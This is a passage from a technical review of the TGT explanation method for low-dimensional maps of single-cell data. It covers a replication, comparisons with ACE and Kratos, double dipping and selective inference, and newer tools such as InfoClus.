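Reijnaers and colleagues published their replication in May 2021 in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications. After updating the original code to run on current software, they reproduced the published numbers exactly with the trained models that Plumb and colleagues had supplied. When they retrained the models, they got very similar results on most datasets, but coverage on Iris fell from 0.833 to 0.66. They attribute the drop to slightly different maps, on which they had to select the groups by hand again.

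Plumb and colleagues argue that if retraining gives the model a different structure, TGT should give a different explanation, because it is meant to explain the model. That is a fair defence of TGT's faithfulness. But the cells are the same in both runs, so a gene that appears in only one explanation is a poor candidate for a biologist to study further.

Reijnaers and colleagues did the least testing on the RNA data, which motivate the method. They could replicate the RNA results only with the model configuration file the original authors had provided, and they left the dataset out of their further experiments because they lacked the computing power.

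Those experiments used their own implementation on six small datasets, including three new ones on wheat seeds, wine and glass. They also replaced the autoencoder with other ways of making the map, including Isomap, which is designed to preserve distances measured along the shape of the data. The table gives the average correctness for four of the seven methods, at the largest number of features tested.

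| Dataset | Variational autoencoder | Principal component analysis | Isomap | Locally linear embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Iris | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Heart | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Seeds | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Wine | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Glass | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Reijnaers and colleagues conclude that TGT works worse on highly nonlinear maps. Isomap and locally linear embedding can lay the data out along a curled line, and a single translation may not move one part of that line onto another. Both methods also usually place a new point using its nearest neighbours in the data, so a translated point far from any real one may land somewhere odd. But the kind of method does not fully determine how well TGT works. Isomap did very well on Seeds, where the autoencoder, the type of model Plumb and colleagues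 used throughout, reached only 0.40.

The wine results are low even with principal component analysis. Reijnaers and colleagues note that the first component captures 99.81% of the variation, and infer that the chemistry of wine depends on a single underlying variable. The choice of units is a likelier reason. Proline, one of the 13 measurements, runs from the hundreds to well over a thousand, while most of the others stay below 30. Without rescaling, the map mostly shows proline, and a translation between groups has to change it by hundreds of units, a change the L1 penalty strongly discourages.

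The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of map. In their own implementation, Reijnaers and colleagues replaced manual selection with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. K-means tends to produce compact groups of similar width, which suit translations. This may be one reason their scores on the original three datasets matched or exceeded those of Plumb and colleagues.

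The threshold ε adds uncertainty. Reijnaers and colleagues rescaled their maps to equal variance but kept the outliers. A few distant points can then squeeze the rest of a map together, which makes the same threshold more lenient. On one map of the glass data, they had to enlarge the scale by another factor of 20 by hand. They suggest setting ε from the variance of each map instead. Small differences between scores on different maps therefore mean little, though the threshold is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.99 versus 0.20.

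## Does the method help a scientist analyse single cells?

A year after the 2020 paper, Plumb and Talwalkar co-wrote *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), which offers a standard for judging the earlier work. They and their co-authors argue that researchers who design explanation methods optimise narrow technical scores while promising broad benefits such as trust or debugging. They propose treating each method as a diagnostic tool, like an X-ray, which can help a doctor find a broken bone but does not reveal a patient's general health. Researchers would then need to show that the method helps with a specific, well-defined task, called a target use case.

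### The standard applied to the 2020 paper

Chen and colleagues set out a taxonomy with methods at one end and uses at the other. The methods fall into eight classes, because each of four kinds of explanation has a local and a global version. The four kinds are attribution, approximation, counterfactual and sample importance, which identifies the training examples that most influenced a model. At the other end are broad goals, such as debugging a model or making a scientific discovery, which researchers should break down into target use cases. Their diagram has a cloud in the middle because few studies have established which methods serve which uses.

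To fill that gap, they propose a workflow with three steps:

1. Problem definition. Researchers and users agree on a task narrow enough to test. In the paper's running example, a data scientist suspects that an image model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. "Debug the model" then becomes "find out whether it relies on objects that tend to appear with the target".
2. Method selection. The team shows that simpler tools do not solve the problem, then picks methods that offer the right kind of insight.
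3. Method evaluation. The team checks faithfulness, which is whether an explanation meets its technical objective, and then usefulness, which is whether it helps someone do the task. Usefulness tests can involve real users or a simulation with a known answer, such as a set of models of which only some have the racket problem.

Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 paper by its code's name, ELDR, as an example of a global counterfactual explanation. They say its original use case was finding the genes that differentiate cell types, and they list coverage as an important proxy metric (an automated score for a technical objective). They do not assess whether the method helps with that use case.

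*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (2020) defines its problem fairly well, since it names a real dataset and a real question, but it has two purposes that can conflict. In the introduction, the aim is to learn which genes distinguish cell types. In the experiments, it is to help practitioners understand the models that produce the maps. If a map reflects how technicians handled the cells, someone checking the model wants to see the genes involved, but a biologist looking for cell types wants to remove them.

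The case for needing a new method is weaker. On the bipolar cells, Plumb and colleagues compared TGT only with DBM. They dismissed hypothesis testing with a brief argument and did not run a test.

They evaluated only faithfulness on those cells, by measuring correctness and coverage and plotting one translation. They did not compare the selected genes with known markers, and no biologist used the output. The comparison would have been easy because Shekhar and colleagues had already published markers for each type. For each pair of types, they could have counted how many known markers appeared among the top ten genes from TGT, from DBM and from a standard test. The fairest markers to use would have been those that had also worked under the microscope, since Shekhar and colleagues first found the markers in the same expression table.

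A list of 250 genes is also probably too long to be readable. Plumb and colleagues call a vector of this length "sparse enough to be human interpretable", but it explains only one pair of groups. If the numbering on the map starts at 0, as it does for the other datasets, there are at least 18 groups and 153 pairs, or 38,250 entries to read.

Biologists can use lists of this length for enrichment analysis, which checks whether a list contains unusually many genes from a known biological process. TGT's lists suit this poorly because genes in the same process often rise and fall together, and the L1 penalty tends to keep one of them and drop the rest. A process that differs between two groups could therefore contribute only one or two genes. A biologist choosing genes to stain under a microscope needs a shorter list, perhaps five genes. TGT's lead over DBM grows as the list gets shorter, but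 that doesn't mean five genes are enough to reach the target group.

### Comparisons by other groups

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ACE*, ran the missing comparison with a statistical test, on different cells. Their own method, Adversarial Clustering Explanation (ACE), trains an autoencoder to make the map and rewrites k-means clustering as a neural network on top of it. It then looks for a small change δ that moves a cell x from cluster s to cluster t, by minimising

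‖δ‖₁ + λ × max(0, 1 + mₛ(x + δ) − mₜ(x + δ))

Here mₛ and mₜ are the network's confidence that the cell belongs to clusters s and t. The second term reaches zero once confidence in t exceeds confidence in s by 1. ACE then ranks genes by the size of their entries in δ. It uses the same L1 penalty as TGT, but it targets cluster membership rather than a mean position on the map, and it does not require explanations for different pairs of clusters to be consistent.

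Lu and colleagues tested ACE on 2,638 human blood cells with measurements for 1,838 genes. They compared it with six other methods, including TGT, which they call GCE, and DESeq2, a standard statistical test that models RNA counts and considers each gene separately. For each cell type, they trained a classifier on each method's top-ranked genes alone to tell that type from the rest. ACE's genes were among the most discriminative, particularly when the classifier used no more than 3% of the genes, or about 55. Only DESeq2 did better, so the kind of method that Plumb and colleagues had dismissed beat all the explanation methods on this measure. ACE's top genes were, however, among the least correlated with one another, which helps an analyst who wants a short list without redundant genes.

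It's unclear how fair the comparison was to TGT. Lu and colleagues state that GCE requires a linear embedding, but TGT needs only a differentiable one. The mistake may come from the derivation, which assumes a linear map for a few steps and then drops the assumption. If Lu and colleagues gave TGT a linear map, it explained a different map from the nonlinear one that defined the groups. They also compared each group with all the others combined. TGT would represent that mixture by its mean, which may lie in an empty part of the map.

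The methods also ranked different genes as important. For CD4 T cells, a type of immune cell, Lu and colleagues took the top 18 genes from each of the seven methods and found no gene that appeared in all seven lists. Four of ACE's 18 appeared in no other list. All four were less active in CD4 T cells than in other types, and two of them, CCL5 and GZMK, are known to be more active in CD8 T cells, a closely related type. Those two genes could help to tell CD4 and CD8 T cells apart, but a biologist who had used only one of the other methods would not have seen them in its top 18.

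Zhou, Du and Chaterji (2022) tested a later system, Kratos, on the same blood cells with a similar classification test. They report that, with the top 1% of genes, Kratos scored on average 5.62% higher than GCE and 3.31% higher than ACE. But Kratos starts by training a neural network on the cells' type labels, which are what an analyst looking at unidentified groups is trying to find. Zhou and colleagues respond that other methods also use labels implicitly. Some evaluations do, but TGT itself can run without them.

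The three systems also started from different maps. Zhou and colleagues measured how well each system's clusters matched the labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Kratos scored 0.85, GCE 0.70 and ACE 0.62. TGT is given its groups, so GCE's score measures the map and the grouping behind it. The 5.62% therefore combines the effect of a better map with any effect of a better explanation, and the two cannot be separated.

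Even a fair classification test would measure only part of what an explanation should do. High accuracy shows that the selected genes carry information about the group, but not that they account for the map, that the explanation gets the size of each difference right, or that the genes are causes. In the 2020 paper's synthetic data, a classifier would do almost as well with the copy (x₄) as with the cause (x₁).

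Accuracy reveals little about which genes are causal, as a test on simulated data shows. Zhou and colleagues generated 20 causal genes, 20 genes that depended on them and 100 noise genes. Kratos was barely better than ACE at finding the causal genes, with an average of 9 among its top 20 for each cell type, compared with 8.8 for ACE. It did have a real advantage in avoiding noise, since the rest of its picks were almost all dependent genes, while ACE's included about five noise genes.

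Classification accuracy is the right measure for a biologist who wants a small panel of genes to identify known cell types in future samples. The genes need to predict the type, whether they cause it or merely correlate with genes that do. Based on the blood cell results, that biologist should start with DESeq2.

### Finding and testing groups in the same data

The blood-cell labels also have a weakness. According to Lu and colleagues, the types came from clustering the cells and then naming each cluster by the genes whose expression differed. A test for such genes naturally does well at recovering groups defined this way. Using the same data to find groups and to compare them makes the differences look more certain than they are, a problem statisticians call double dipping.

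Suppose 100 cells are all of one type, and one gene's measured expression varies among them only through noise, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm set to find two groups splits the cells into a half with lower expression and a half with higher expression. The mean of the upper half is about 1.6 higher than the mean of the lower half, and an ordinary t-test gives a t of about 13, which would almost never happen by chance if the groups had been chosen in advance. The halves differ only because the algorithm used these same measurements to separate the cells.

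Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated double dipping with 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. When there were no real clusters, the intervals contained the true difference only 37% of the time. This rose to 86% with a medium signal and 91% with a strong one. Double dipping therefore does little harm when cell types are clearly distinct and matters most for faint subdivisions, which are also the groups an analyst is least sure about.

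TGT does not calculate p-values, so it cannot overstate significance the way a t-test does, but a scientist cannot use its scores to detect a false group either. In the example, with r(x) = x, adding 1.6 to the lower half moves about 89% of its cells into the range of the upper half, so the translation would have a correctness of about 0.9 even though the two groups do not exist.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) sorts statisticians' remedies into three families. Conditional methods, also called selective inference, calculate how large a difference to expect given that the algorithm chose these groups. Splitting one bell curve down the middle always produces a large gap, so a gap of 1.6 is unsurprising under this calculation. Zhang, Kamath and Tse published a test of this kind for single-cell data in 2019, Chen and Witten published one for k-means in 2023,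 and Chen and Gao published one for individual features in 2025.

*Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) applies a new conditional test to three distinct types of mouse brain cell. The test works with Leiden clustering, which groups cells by their links to similar cells. The ordinary test gives p-values below 10⁻⁵⁴, while the conditional test gives p-values between 0.0003 and 0.003. The types still differ under the conditional test, but the evidence is far weaker than under the ordinary one.

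Another approach is to find the groups in one part of the data and test them in another. Count splitting does this by dividing each cell's RNA copies at random between two tables, so that every cell appears in both. Dividing the cells instead would leave the clusters found in one set without defined counterparts in the other, and assigning the new cells to the nearest cluster would sort them by expression again. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the noise in the two tables is independent. Real counts often vary more than that, so researchers have also developed a version for the negative binomial distribution. *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (2026) extends the idea to models that describe each cell as a mixture of gene programmes.

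The remaining family uses synthetic data. Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ClusterDE*, warn that double dipping produces false marker genes even when the clusters are spurious. To correct for this, they compare the real results with those from simulated cells that have no separate types, which shows how many "markers" the procedure finds when there are none.

Plumb and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that every analysis of a map assumes that the model learned meaningful structure, whether the analyst uses TGT, a statistical test or manual inspection. They call the concern "largely orthogonal to our work" because practitioners already rely on these maps and have verified some of them.

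This division of labour is reasonable for the bipolar cells, whose types have support from microscopy. It works less well for new data, where the analyst may be using the explanation to decide whether a group means anything. Talwalkar and his co-authors also claim that TGT finds real patterns in the data, which depends on the quality of the map.

Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, developed a test for the setting closest to TGT's, in which a neural network makes the map and an algorithm then finds clusters on it. For each gene, their method varies the difference between the two cluster means, finds which values would have led to the same clusters, and compares the observed difference with only those values.

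The test is valid only if the network was fixed in advance or trained on independent data. Mizui and colleagues point out that training it on the same cells makes the training part of how the groups were selected from the data, which their theory does not cover. Plumb and colleagues trained scvis on the same cells they then compared, and someone picked the groups by hand, a step that no formula can reproduce. The test also assumes normally distributed data with a known covariance. The workflow in the 2020 paper therefore has no exact correction yet.

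Count splitting is a practical way round this. An analyst could train the map, pick the groups and run TGT on one table, then run an ordinary test on the selected genes in the other. If the data were pure noise, as in the one-type example, the second table would show no real difference. Testing 250 genes instead of thousands also requires a milder correction for multiple tests, which eases the trade-off between power and false positives that Plumb and colleagues raised.

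### Other tools now available

An analyst who has a map but no groups yet can try InfoClus (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025), which chooses the groups and their explanations together. It starts from a hierarchy of possible clusters on the map and searches for the grouping that gives the most information for the least complexity. A feature is informative if its distribution within a cluster differs greatly from its distribution in the whole dataset, and each extra feature adds complexity. InfoClus also works with ordinary t-SNE, which TGT cannot use.

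Lai and colleagues tested InfoClus on 2,500 mouse spleen cells with nine measured features, allowing two to five features per cluster, and compared the results with labels experts had assigned by hand. InfoClus described one cluster as high in the protein CD19 and low in CD3, and another as the reverse. The experts had used the same two proteins to identify B cells and T cells. This is closer to a test of usefulness than anything in the 2020 paper's single-cell experiment, though nine features is far fewer than thousands of genes. InfoClus also describes how each cluster differs from the whole dataset, not from another cluster. Because it favours groups whose features stand out, an analyst should not test those features on the same cells.

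*Cluster LOCO* (2026) addresses the double-dipping problem by measuring how much each feature contributes to a clustering's ability to generalise. It applies this measure to immune cells as an alternative to clustering the cells and then testing for marker genes.

Biologists who want to know what a treatment would do to a cell need a different kind of model. In *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train a network to describe each cell by named concepts, such as cell type or drug treatment, plus a remainder that covers everything else. To edit a cell, the user changes one concept and keeps the remainder fixed, and the network generates a new expression profile. Such an edit can change all the genes that normally vary with the concept, unlike a sparse translation.

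The model needs training data with annotated concepts, so an analyst cannot use it to identify an unknown group. Its predictions also assume that the remainder is independent of the concepts, which may not hold if, for example, doctors gave a drug mainly to sicker patients. Andersson and colleagues checked edits to individual cells on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. On three real datasets they could compare only whole populations of cells, because nobody can observe the same cell both with and without a treatment.
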